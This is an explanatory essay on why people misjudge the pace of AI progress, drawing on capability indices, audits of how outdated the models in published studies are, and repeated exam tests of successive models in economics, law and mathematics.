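
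In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, which early models did badly. In April 2026, a model small enough to run on his laptop drew a better pelican than Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.7. He concluded that the test had stopped being useful, not that the laptop model was more capable.

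A user can experience both effects in the same week. AI has long answered their everyday questions well, and it still fails at the job they would most like to hand over, so they see no progress in either.

### August 2025: a stall that the index does not show

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using the new model to talking to an expert with a doctorate. Many users were disappointed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Within a week, Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* what would happen if AI did not get much better than this.

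The index gives little support to the idea of a stall. Epoch's straight line, traced back from November 2026 at 14 points a year, passes through about 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150.0. Epoch fixed that score by definition, but the definition doesn't require GPT-5 to fall on the line. If progress had stopped, later models' scores would have shifted the line well away from GPT-5's. Critics in August 2025 did not have those later models, but they could have compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, which scores about 24 points lower.

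Users were probably disappointed partly because they had already seen most of that 24-point gain in earlier models. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored within about eight points of GPT-5, and o3 followed in April. A new model takes the lead on the index about every seven weeks, and at the usual rate the top score rises by less than two points in that time. Anyone who compared GPT-5 with the best model they had used that summer was looking for a gain too small to notice in conversation. The name also encouraged them to expect another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

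Because of the ceiling effect, people who asked easy questions saw less of the gain. What users saw also depended on the configuration they got. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a set of models behind an automatic switch that set how much reasoning each question got. The day after the launch, Altman said that the switch had been broken for part of the day, which made GPT-5 seem far less intelligent. Some of the disappointed users had therefore not tried the configuration that produced the score.

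The critics had a stronger case about the promises made for GPT-5, which fell well short of an expert with a doctorate in every subject. A model can be exactly on trend and still be much worse than its maker advertised. The complaint was fair as a judgment of GPT-5's capability in August 2025, but the slope of the index had not changed.

### November 2025: a leap that the index does not show

Three months later, programmers began to report the opposite. On 4 January, Willison (2026) described models becoming "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", which opened up many harder coding problems. By May he said that coding agents had gone from often working to mostly working, so he no longer had to spend most of his time on their mistakes. His criterion is the one in the table above, where an agent becomes worthwhile once fixing its mistakes takes less time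 than the agent saves.

Willison collected accounts from others who noticed the same thing. The writer and former software executive Paul Ford said that Anthropic's Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. Max Woolf, a sceptic about coding agents, gave them work he thought would take him months, hoping they would fail, but they kept completing it correctly. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that agents "basically didn't work" before December. These are experienced people describing their own work, but programmers who noticed no change had less reason to publish.

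Scores on the ECI rose at almost exactly their usual rate that autumn. GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December, scored about 155, some five points above GPT-5, which was released four months earlier. Because the ECI is an average, a jump in coding alone might not show up in it. But there was not much of a jump on SWE-bench Verified either, the coding benchmark that companies quoted most at the time. In November, Willison listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%, Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2% and the new GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 77.9%. Five days later, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that most of these accounts credit. Going from 77.2% to 80.9% removes about a sixth of the remaining failures, which is a real gain but much too small to turn a tool that doesn't work into one that does.

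Short benchmark problems may understate the change, because small gains per step multiply over a long job. If so, the models did suddenly become much more useful, even though the underlying improvement was gradual. Willison also attributes the change partly to training, as OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 training their models on coding tasks with checkable answers, especially for use in their own harnesses. The programmers' reports are good evidence that a large class of jobs had become worth delegating, but weaker evidence that the pace of change had increased.

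The timing of people's trials probably made the change look sharper. Fowler (2026) notes in *November Inflection* that the Christmas break gave busy people two weeks to try the new models. Someone who had last tested a coding agent in April and tried again at Christmas saw eight months of progress, about nine ECI points, in one afternoon. Willison and Fowler also both misremember GPT-5.2 as a November release, although OpenAI released it on 11 December.

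Even Willison did not recognise the turning point on the day. In the heading of his post about the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, he remarked that new models were becoming harder to evaluate. Eleven days earlier, he had thought GPT-5.1 drew worse pelicans than GPT-5. He then became too enthusiastic. Over the holiday he started wildly ambitious projects, including a slow and buggy version of the programming language JavaScript that nobody needed, and he has since quietly abandoned quite a few of them.

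### When an impressive start misleads

Enthusiasts tend to misread an early success as a sign that the same approach will reach the final goal. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012) argued that AI researchers had repeatedly taken such a success as the first step on a continuous path to human-level intelligence, and so counted every later improvement, however small, as progress towards it. He quotes his brother Stuart's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be on its way to the moon. The monkey is getting measurably higher, but the tree has a top, and climbing it gives no sign that the rest of the journey needs a rocket.

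Self-driving cars are the usual example. In 2004 no vehicle finished a desert race for driverless cars organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. A year later five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years, and in 2016 Elon Musk promised a drive across the United States without human intervention by the end of 2017. Neither happened on time. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded city by city.

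The forecasters had extrapolated a trend in demonstrations to a product that must be far more reliable. American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road, so a faultless run of 132 miles is almost no evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver. The last problems to solve are also rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, which a planned route may never include. The threshold effect can therefore also mislead people who have watched a system improve for years, because they can badly misjudge how far away the threshold is.

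However, the case supports only part of Dreyfus's argument. The forecasts underestimated how much work remained, but the early cars were a step toward driverless taxis, which did arrive, though late and in limited areas. Dreyfus's own example of a promising start that led nowhere, the rule-based AI of the 1960s, fits his description much better.

Someone impressed by one good AI answer and someone put off because an AI misread their lease are making the same mistake, since each is judging a trend from one observation. A series of measurements solves that problem, but it can still rise steadily while measuring something other than the goal, as the height of a monkey climbing a tree would if the goal were to reach the moon.

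### Whether to trust the curve

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, argued for extrapolating the trend in AI capability in his September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared talk of an AI plateau to the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people looked at small case numbers and ignored how fast they were doubling. In his view, some people saw that models still made programming errors and wrongly inferred that they would never program well. Others chatted with two successive models, noticed little difference and wrongly concluded that progress had ended.

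Schrittwieser compared these impressions with two kinds of measurement. METR's time horizons had been doubling about every seven months for years, and the newest models were on or above the trend. Since METR's tasks were all in software, he added GDPval, OpenAI's test on work from 44 occupations. In it, professionals compare a model's output with an expert's without knowing which is which. They judged Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, at least as good as the expert in nearly half of the comparisons. Schrittwieser extended the trends to the end of 2027 and argued that a sudden stop after years of steady improvement would be very surprising. He works for a company that sells these systems, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but anyone can inspect the measurements.

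A sceptic can answer that infections eventually stop doubling too. Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most or all exponential processes eventually meet a limit, and that a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, may describe the long run better. The early part of a logistic curve is almost impossible to distinguish from endless exponential growth. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of its original value, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 90%. The error bars on time horizons are far too wide to reveal a 10% slowdown. The steady doubling that Schrittwieser cites is therefore evidence that no strong slowdown had begun, but it doesn't show where the ceiling is. AI progress also depends on spending, which has grown much faster than the economy and cannot do so indefinitely.

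Evidence from the year after the essay supported his view. The ECI stayed on its trend line or rose above it, while people who had read August 2025 as a plateau would have expected it to flatten. For forecasts of a year or so, the recent trend has been a better guide than the general rule that trends fade. The same evidence is much weaker support for extending the trend ten years, because a limit has more time to take effect.

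The other reply is that benchmarks exaggerate what systems can do in practice. Their tasks are well specified and clearly scored, and real work is often neither. This is largely right about the level of capability, as the top models' failures on Epoch's in-house tasks suggest, but it doesn't necessarily mean that progress is slower. Suppose a model can handle office tasks only a tenth as long as its measured horizon. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so at a doubling time of four to seven months, performance on office tasks is 13 to 23 months behind the benchmark. If the ratio stays constant, both improve at the same rate. Practical progress is slower than measured progress only if the gap is widening, for example because developers tune their models to the tests. Checking this requires at least two comparisons of benchmark and office performance, made some time apart.

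## Finding out which system a belief rests on

Two people who disagree about what AI can do may each be right about the system they used. One may have tried a free chatbot two summers ago, while the other uses a paid coding agent every day. Before they argue about AI in general, each should find out which system their belief comes from and how old that system is. This may take only a few minutes and sometimes settles the disagreement.

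### Six questions to ask

The same questions apply to a personal trial, a colleague's story and a published study.

| Question | The belief can stand if | It needs a discount or a new test if |
|---|---|---|
| Which model was it? | Someone can name the release, and it is still near the top of the index | Only a brand name survives, such as "ChatGPT" |
| When was the trial? | It took place in the last few months | It is more than a year old, or nobody noted the date |
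| Which tier? | It was the maker's best model, or the one people will actually use | It was a small or free model |
| Was reasoning on? | It was on, or the task needs only one step | It was off or unknown, and the task needs several steps |
| Which tools did it have? | It had what a person doing the job would have, such as the full document | It had to answer from memory or from an extract |
| Who scored it? | Someone who can recognise a wrong answer checked it | The user went by how the answer sounded |

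Answers in the right-hand column weaken the evidence from failures more than the evidence from successes. If a small model without tools once misread a lease, that is weak evidence about whether a larger, newer one would. If the small model read the lease correctly, the larger one probably can too, so the belief that AI can read such a lease is fairly safe to keep. However, a new version can be worse at a particular task, as GPT-5.1 seemed to be at drawing pelicans, and a success that nobody checked is weak evidence however recent it is.

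The first three answers can be used to estimate the discount roughly in ECI points, either from two scores or, for a frontier model, from the date alone. Differences in reasoning, tools and scoring can't be converted into ECI points. If one of those is the weak point and a decision depends on the belief, only repeating the test will fix it.

Suppose the person with the misread lease goes through the list. They remember using the free version of "ChatGPT" two years ago, but don't know whether it used reasoning. They pasted in three clauses instead of the whole document. They did check the answer against the lease, so the error was real, but they can conclude only that a free chatbot misread three clauses two years ago. They need to repeat the test only if they have a lease to sign.

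### Two groups of users

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy described two groups of people who talk past each other about AI. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the first group had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and based their opinion on its silly mistakes. The second used the latest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking or Claude Opus 4.6, in harnesses such as Codex or Claude Code for professional work in programming, mathematics and research. Karpathy thought both groups were reporting real behaviour. The voice mode did fumble very simple questions, and Codex could work for an hour and coherently restructure a whole code base.

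A current product can run on an old model. Willison (2026) pointed out that the voice mode ran on a "much older, much weaker model" than people would expect, since they naturally assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one. When a user asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ended, it answered April 2024, and Willison concluded that it belonged to the generation of GPT-4o. (Models can be wrong about themselves, so this answer is only a clue.) GPT-4o scores 128.8 on the index, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which was already available, scores 158.6. Someone who tried the voice mode that week was therefore judging a system about 30 points, or two years of progress, behind GPT-5.4 Pro, even though the trial itself was recent.

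Karpathy also said that recent gains are concentrated in technical work, and he gave two reasons. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. That works best when a program can check the result, for example by running code against tests. No program can check in the same way whether a letter of condolence is good. Technical work is also worth more to business customers, so companies assign more staff to it.

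If he is right, two people can use the same model in the same week, with the same settings, and still disagree about how fast AI is improving. A programmer sees the agent finish jobs it could not do last year, while someone who asks for advice on a difficult colleague notices hardly any change. The six questions therefore only make sense when asked about a specific task. They also apply to enthusiasts, who may be wrong to infer from a year of progress in coding that AI has become equally good at leases.

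Karpathy gave an informed impression and did not count either group. The difference between fields may also come partly from measurement. As The Decoder notes, gains in code and mathematics are especially easy to measure, so equal progress in writing might attract less attention.

Surveys give some idea of how many people have first-hand evidence. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half (49%) used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, when the question was slightly different, and 24% used them daily. ChatGPT was the most widely used, by 44% of adults, followed by Gemini (24%) and Copilot (17%), while 6% used Claude. The most common purpose was searching for information (42%), and 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work.

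These figures show which brands people use and for what, but not which models. A ChatGPT user may have the smallest free model or the largest paid one, so anyone in the 44% could belong to either of Karpathy's groups. But since people mostly use chatbots to look things up, many of them probably see little of the technical progress that impresses the second group.

Other people judge AI without using a chatbot at all. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they had. At least 11% of adults must read these summaries without using a chatbot, and they have little reason to ask which model wrote the text on a search page. The survey also found that 63% think AI is advancing too quickly, so at least 14% of adults hold that view without using a chatbot. That view is partly an opinion about what the pace should be,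 but any idea they have of the actual pace must come largely from other people's reports.

### What published studies tested

Published research is often no more recent than a friend's anecdote, though it ought to be a better source because researchers choose their tasks carefully and score them properly. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far behind the frontier the tested models are.

The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, in medicine, law, coding or education for example, and reported a numerical result. For each paper, they took the ECI score of the model tested, or the highest score if there were several, and subtracted it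 from the score of the best model available to the public at the time of the test. They could do this for 12,668 papers.

The median gap was 10.45 points, about nine months of progress at the recent pace. Of the papers, 17% had tested the best model available. But the gap grew by 4.07 points for each later year of publication, because researchers moved to new models more slowly than companies released them. In papers from the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

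After correcting for classification errors, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested, and the odds of this rise by 23% a year. Full papers often omit details of the test too. Of the papers whose full text they could process, 18% gave the date of the test. Among those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21% stated whether it was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model. Readers will often find no answer to several of the six questions, so the researchers propose a reporting checklist.

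The researchers found no clear difference in model age between papers with negative conclusions and papers with positive ones. The negative papers used models 0.29 points closer to the frontier, a gap well within the range that chance could produce. The age of the model therefore needs checking in encouraging studies as much as in discouraging ones.

### Why the audit has two different gaps

Among the 746 papers that state when they ran their test and whose model has a score, the median gap is 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. The two figures differ partly because of a guess about dates and partly because of which papers are in the smaller group.

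For a paper without a test date, the researchers assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. Assuming an earlier test date makes the gap smaller, because the frontier was lower then. The median gap would be 14.84 points with no delay between testing and publication, 7.74 with a delay of 270 days, and 3.83 with a delay of a year.

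That last figure is close to the 3.52 of the dated papers, but the match doesn't show that a typical study appears a year after its test. For more than 5,000 papers, a year before publication is earlier than the release of the model they tested. The calculation moves those tests to release day, when a model is usually at its closest to the frontier, and this lowers the median even if the true delay was much shorter.

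The dated papers are also unrepresentative. About 28% of medical papers gave a date, compared with 5% of coding papers. The researchers could find dates only in papers whose full text they could obtain, which come disproportionately from 2023 and 2024. The median gap was 2.21 points in papers from 2024, probably because the frontier had been moving slowly, and 14.01 in papers from 2025 onwards. The lower figure may therefore partly reflect the earlier period. Nobody has worked out how much of the difference comes from each cause.

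The headline figure is also uncertain because the main model in 1,897 papers was simply "ChatGPT", which the researchers treated as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The full text of 189 of these papers did name a model, and the assumption had made the gap too large in 119 cases and too small in none. A rule that accounts for the test date lowers the overall median to 9.01. Assuming instead that every unnamed ChatGPT was the best OpenAI model then available in the product, on any plan, lowers it to 2.21. This assumption is extreme, since many of the studies whose text names a model had used an older one. The audit is strong evidence that researchers usually test models behind the frontier, but much weaker evidence of how far behind those models are.

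For a reader, the most useful of these figures may be 14.84. It treats nearly all papers as if the test took place on the day of publication, so it is roughly how far the tested model was behind the frontier that day. It requires hardly any guessing about when the researchers did their work, though it still depends on the assumption about ChatGPT. For someone who reads a typical paper a year after publication, the gap grows by another 14 points, which puts the paper's model nearly 30 points behind the best one they can use by then.

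### Trials, journals and preprints

Two other audits measured the lag in time instead of points. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) analysed 11,628 records from the medical database PubMed, dated January 2023 to June 2026. For records that named a model in the title or abstract, they measured one form of evaluation lag, the time from the model's release to the study's publication. The average rose from about four months at the start of 2023 to eighteen months in mid-2026. Medical researchers did move to newer models, and the average would have reached almost 33 months if they had kept to the mix they used in 2023.

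The lag depends heavily on the type of study. The median preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, tested a model released 3 months earlier. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI, are the design doctors trust most, but they tend to test the oldest models. The median trial tested one released 21 months earlier, and half the trials didn't identify the version in their title or abstract.

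These figures probably understate the lag. The method counts each study as using the newest release in its model family at the time of publication, even if the researchers used an earlier one. For example, a trial that began with the first GPT-4 counts as a trial of the latest GPT-4 available when the study was published.

This also weakens the researchers' explanation that trials lag more because of the models their designers choose than because trials are slow. They found that 62% of trials had tested a family whose maker had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs. But that comparison includes only 22 trials, and crediting them with the newest release hides any delay in those cases. A slow trial is also more likely to still be running after its model has been discontinued.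 Designers could probably choose newer models than they do, but the data aren't enough to tell how much of the lag this would remove.

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, individually checked 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days at publication, with medians of 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the model families tested already had a newer public version. Only three studies had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. Iacono coded the studies alone and picked them for variety, so these numbers are not estimates for the whole field, but they agree in direction with the larger audits.

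His list also includes three preprints that appeared on the same day in July 2026. The newest model tested in each was between 455 and 722 days old, so a recent publication date doesn't guarantee a recent model, any more than a recent trial of the voice mode does.

### Tracing one result

Suppose a journal publishes a randomised trial in June 2026 whose abstract concludes that AI does not improve doctors' diagnoses. The set-up follows a clinical study that Gringras and Salahshoor made up. A hospital manager reads the trial in November 2026 and finds in the methods that it took place in October 2024. Half the doctors had access to GPT-4o mini, with no reasoning option or web search, and the other half worked without AI. Specialists graded every diagnosis without knowing which group it came from.

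The doctors used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o that scores below GPT-4o's 128.8. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models the month before the trial, which brought the top score to 136.6. The doctors' model was therefore more than 7.8 points behind the best one available.

*Age.* By November 2026 Epoch's trend line has reached about 168, another 31 points, so the tested model is at least 39 points behind in total. On WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, the index's formula predicts a score of at most 21% for the old model and about 86% for one at 168. A gap of this size can therefore turn failure into success on some tasks, though these figures don't estimate performance at diagnosis.

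A current model could be set to reason at length and look up the medical literature. Either might help, but the manager can't calculate by how much.

The scoring is the strongest part of the study. Expert graders who did not know the group assignments are better judges than most chatbot users.

The manager should conclude only that in October 2024, access to GPT-4o mini without search did not noticeably improve these doctors' diagnoses of these cases. The result is weak evidence about current models. If the hospital is deciding whether to buy a current system, it should test that system on similar cases with its own doctors.

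A current model might also have failed. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". Their audit measures how old and how weak the tested models were, and only a new test could show whether a particular result would change. If the doctors in the trial often ignored correct suggestions, they might ignore a more accurate model's suggestions too, and the trial's conclusion might hold for years. If the model's suggestions were usually wrong, the conclusion could already be out of date. The manager should check the results for how often the suggestions were correct and how often the doctors ignored correct ones, because this matters more than the 39 points.

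### What an old trial is still good for

In medicine, a reader who ignored trials because of their dates and relied on preprints would lose nearly all the evidence about what happens when people use these systems. Only 84 of the 11,628 records in the PubMed audit were randomised trials. Of the trials that named a model, half had tested one at least 21 months old, so a strict age limit would leave very few.

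A preprint that tests this month's model on examination questions is current, but it answers a narrower question than a trial does. It can show that the model matches a list of symptoms to the right disease, but not whether a tired doctor at the end of a shift makes better decisions with the model than without it, because no doctor took part. A trial can show this, since random assignment makes the two groups alike except in their access to the AI. Its findings about the doctors, including how well they diagnose unaided and how readily they follow bad advice, may also remain useful after the model is replaced. Iacono makes a similar point about findings on trust and ways of working, but notes that the model is still part of what researchers tested. He would keep slower studies and narrow the claims people base on them.

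Trial results could also stay relevant for longer. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that designers specify the newest model available when they register the trial, and adapt as new ones come out. But changing models partway through makes the result an average over several systems, and there may be too few patients for each to show whether the newest one did better. Designers could instead treat the model as replaceable and test the procedure for using it. For instance, a trial could compare doctors who write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's with doctors who see the AI's first. If the order matters with one model, it may well matter with the next.

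## What happened when people repeated their tests

Iacono found that researchers rarely repeat a test on a newer model. But a few people, including two economists, a group of law professors and METR, have tested successive systems in the same way and kept dated records. Some found a large improvement within months. Others found almost none, in one case with a model that had shown a large improvement in someone else's test.

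### A D in January and an A in the spring

Economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm exam in labour economics after fellow economist Alex Tabarrok assured him that AI could already beat most of their students. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D on a scale where an A starts at 60. Caplan published the result on 9 January 2023, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. He was only a little amazed by the software and suspected that enthusiasts were picking out its best answers.

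Caplan also estimated in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he doubted that AI was an exception. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, bet him $500 that it was. By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choosing, which gets one attempt at each. Barnett wins if it gets at least an A-minus on five of them. One reader objected that anyone who always expects a new technology to disappoint will usually be right, but will miss every technology that matters until it is too obvious to ignore.

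OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and another reader, Collin Gray, gave it the same exam. Caplan marked the answers himself and reports in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it earned 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. This was about three months after the D. He would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029, so the A came years earlier than he expected. He did not concede the bet, but he cut his estimated chance of winning to between 10% and 15%. He also became much more hopeful that the next version of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could illustrate his graphic novel, although an economics exam is very little evidence about drawing.

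Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his blog post about the exam during training. Friends assured him that it had not, but he checked by giving it an exam from a course he had never taught before. On 3 April, Caplan (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

Because the exam was new, GPT-4 could not have seen leaked answers, but it had probably read some of Caplan's published work. That may have helped with two of the six questions, which name Caplan and ask how he explains something. His students could read his work too, and they had taken the course. Caplan also took off marks for hedging. When GPT-4 wrote that a universal basic income "might not" do as much good as targeted charity, he called this a gross understatement, and a reader accused him of marking down disagreement with his politics.

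Barnett separately gave GPT-4 the original midterm and tried to mark it as strictly as Caplan would. He gave it 66, close to Caplan's 73, but their marks for individual questions were much further apart.

| Question | Caplan's mark | Barnett's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of blackouts on labour demand | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| Krugman on lost jobs | 10/10 | 7/10 |
| Licensing of car mechanics | 3/10 | 2/10 |
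| Landsburg on immigration | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Credit markets and education | 4/10 | 10/10 |
| IQ and the return to college | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage | 17/20 | 8/20 |
| Trade between two countries' workers | 15/20 | 9/20 |

The eight differences add up to 31 points, but they mostly cancelled out in the total score. Some came from the model, which called the statement about credit markets false in Gray's run and true in Barnett's. Others may have come from the marking, since Barnett is not an economics teacher. Someone who tried GPT-4 only on the credit question could have formed a good or bad opinion of it, depending on the run. The overall grade is more reliable, because both runs got an A from different markers.

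### Four marks out of ninety

In early April 2023 Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, gave ChatGPT nine questions from final exams in his second-year course. It scored zero, according to *ChatGPT fails economics*, a post on his blog, The Big Questions. Several readers suggested that he had used the wrong model, so one of them, who had a GPT-4 subscription, ran the exam again. The follow-up post, *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, reports a score of 4 out of 90, while the median student gets about 75%.

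In one question that GPT-4 got wrong, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price. A shopper who likes both equally wants to buy whichever is better for society. GPT-4 recommended the pear because competitive markets are efficient and monopolies are not. That is true of markets in general, but the question was about a single purchase. A competitive price equals the cost of producing one more pear, while a monopolist charges more than the cost of producing one more apple. Since the prices are equal, the apple took fewer resources to produce, so the shopper should buy the apple.

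Readers disputed some of the marking. In another question, a government gives free coffee to 100 people queuing for raspberries. Each cup costs $1 and is worth 75 cents to the person who drinks it. GPT-4 put the loss to society at $25. Landsburg's answer was $100, because free coffee makes queuing more attractive, so people join the queue or get up earlier until the extra effort cancels out the benefit. One reader thought many economists with doctorates would miss this. GPT-4 also took a slightly different exam from the students, with equations instead of graphs and, in two questions, a condition that Landsburg had accidentally left out. None of this changes the result much, and even with full marks for the coffee question, GPT-4 would have scored only 14 out of 90.

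The prompt may have mattered more. One reader got the right answer to the fruit question twice in a row by telling GPT-4 to consider only this particular purchase and work through it step by step. Landsburg at first assumed the model had found his post online, but the reader had not given it web access. The score of 4 out of 90 may therefore understate GPT-4's capability, although only someone who already knew what made the question tricky could have written that prompt.

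Nearly a year later, *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg's Economics Exam*, a post on another economics blog, Marginal Revolution, described trying some of the same questions on Anthropic's new model, by many accounts the best at the time. Claude failed badly and made the same mistake about the fruit. It reached the right answer after several rounds of leading questions, but, as the post points out, that isn't very useful to someone who doesn't already know the answer.

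The most recent comment under Landsburg's post asks him to try o1 or a reasoning model from DeepSeek. He has not replied there, and no score for a reasoning model on the full exam seems to have appeared elsewhere. People who cite the exam as evidence of what AI cannot do are therefore citing results from models released in 2023 and early 2024.

### Why the same model passed one exam and failed the other

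Caplan's midterm partly tests whether students know what particular economists have argued. GPT-4 got full marks on two such questions, for describing Krugman's view of lost jobs and Landsburg's view of immigration. When a reader of Bet On It replaced those two marks with the average of the other true-or-false questions, the total fell from 73 to 63.5, just above the cut-off for an A. GPT-4 did worst on the question of whether licensing raises mechanics' wages, which required it to apply supply and demand to a new case. Nearly all of Landsburg's questions are of that kind, and he designs them so that the obvious textbook answer is wrong. The contrast between the two tests isn't perfect, because GPT-4 also got full marks from Caplan for a cost-benefit calculation about a pandemic.

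Under the formula behind the ECI, one improvement in capability could account for both pairs of results. Suppose that GPT-4 was 15 points more capable than ChatGPT, that the difficulty of Caplan's midterm lay midway between the two models, that the other exam was 35 points harder, and that both exams had a slope of 0.12. The expected score would rise from 29% to 71% on Caplan's midterm, but only from 0.6% to 3.6% on the harder exam, or from about half a mark to three marks out of 90. These values are invented to fit the results, so they are not evidence of either exam's real difficulty. On the same values, Claude Fable 5, which is 36 points above GPT-4, would score about 74% on the harder exam, close to the median student.

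Either professor's results alone would have misled readers about AI in general. Caplan's results suggest that a few months can take a model from a D to the top of the class. A reader who saw only those might have expected GPT-4 to do well on Landsburg's exam too. Landsburg's results suggest that an expensive upgrade makes no difference, and he wrote that his students could stop worrying about being overtaken "anytime soon". He based that judgement of pace on two models tested within days of each other. When Barnett offered him a bet on the years up to 2028, Landsburg kept to what the exam could support, replying that he was close to agnostic about 2028 and had only learned what AI could not do in 2023.

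Caplan's two scores do not measure the pace either. A rise of 42 points every three months would have taken the next model past the exam's maximum of 100 by the summer. Companies also release models at irregular intervals, so two results on either side of a major release will exaggerate the usual speed.

### Law exams in three rounds

Professors at the University of Maryland's law school have given their final exams to a series of OpenAI models and graded the answers on the same curve they use for students. Each model's grade therefore depends on how its answers compare with those of that year's students.

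TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports the first two rounds. GPT-4-turbo would have received grades between D and B+. Three semesters later, in spring 2025, o3 got three A+s, an A, an A-minus, two B+s and a B.

The professors could explain two of the lower grades. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, a central case in administrative law, but o3's training data did not include the new decision. In the exam on secured transactions (loans backed by property), the professors had forgotten to give o3 an important part of the instructions. In a third subject, they tried giving o3 the professor's 70,000 words of class notes, and it did slightly worse with them than without. So even with careful testers, o3 lost marks because of how it was set up, and the class notes may have lowered its score although they looked helpful.

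In spring 2026 the professors tested GPT-5.5 at a higher reasoning setting than they had used for o3. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* lists the model's grades as two A+s, five As (two of which were probably A-minuses), and a B+. The professors concluded that GPT-5.5 had not noticeably outperformed o3 and had arguably done worse. The ABA Journal's answer, in *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*, was "Maybe not".

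Whether GPT-5.5 did better or worse than o3 depends on which exams are counted. If an A is worth 4 points, a plus or minus adds or subtracts a third of a point, and the two doubtful grades were A-minuses, o3 averaged 3.79 and GPT-5.5 averaged 3.92. Leaving out the two exams with known faults raises o3's average to 4.00, but this drops two of o3's worst grades and none of GPT-5.5's. A fair comparison would leave out the same two subjects in both years.

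A true plateau is possible, and the professors note that results on other legal benchmarks look similar. The ceiling effect would still hide some progress, because o3 had already earned the highest grade, an A+, in three subjects and was within a few steps of it in most of the others. The professors also accept that eight exams are a small sample and that the difference may be noise.

The best reading of all three rounds is that the models improved a great deal between late 2023 and spring 2025, and that these exams can no longer show clearly whether they are still improving. Someone who saw only two consecutive rounds would be misled, because the first two suggest rapid progress in law and the last two suggest that progress had stopped.

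### A set of problems and an open problem

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, repeated his test with exactly the same questions. In August 2023, he and Scott Aaronson gave 105 original science and mathematics problems, at high-school and college level, to GPT-4 with two plug-ins for calculation and programming. *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024) describes how OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, handled the same problems in September 2024. o1-preview did significantly better than GPT-4 but was well short of perfect, and it still often failed on problems about objects in space. Reusing the questions makes the two rounds easier to compare, but it also raises the worry about leaked answers that led Caplan to write a new exam.

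The computer scientist Donald Knuth tried ChatGPT on 20 questions of his own in April 2023. Almost three years later, he learned that Claude Opus 4.6, a model released three weeks earlier, had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. His note about it, *Claude's Cycles*, opens with "Shock! Shock!" and says he will have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

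Knuth didn't repeat his 20 questions with Claude, so his two encounters are not a test and a re-test. An unsolved mathematical problem also has little in common with a list of questions for a chatbot. The 2026 result shows that a model could do something that would have been remarkable for any system in 2023, but it doesn't show how much better Claude would have done on the original questions.

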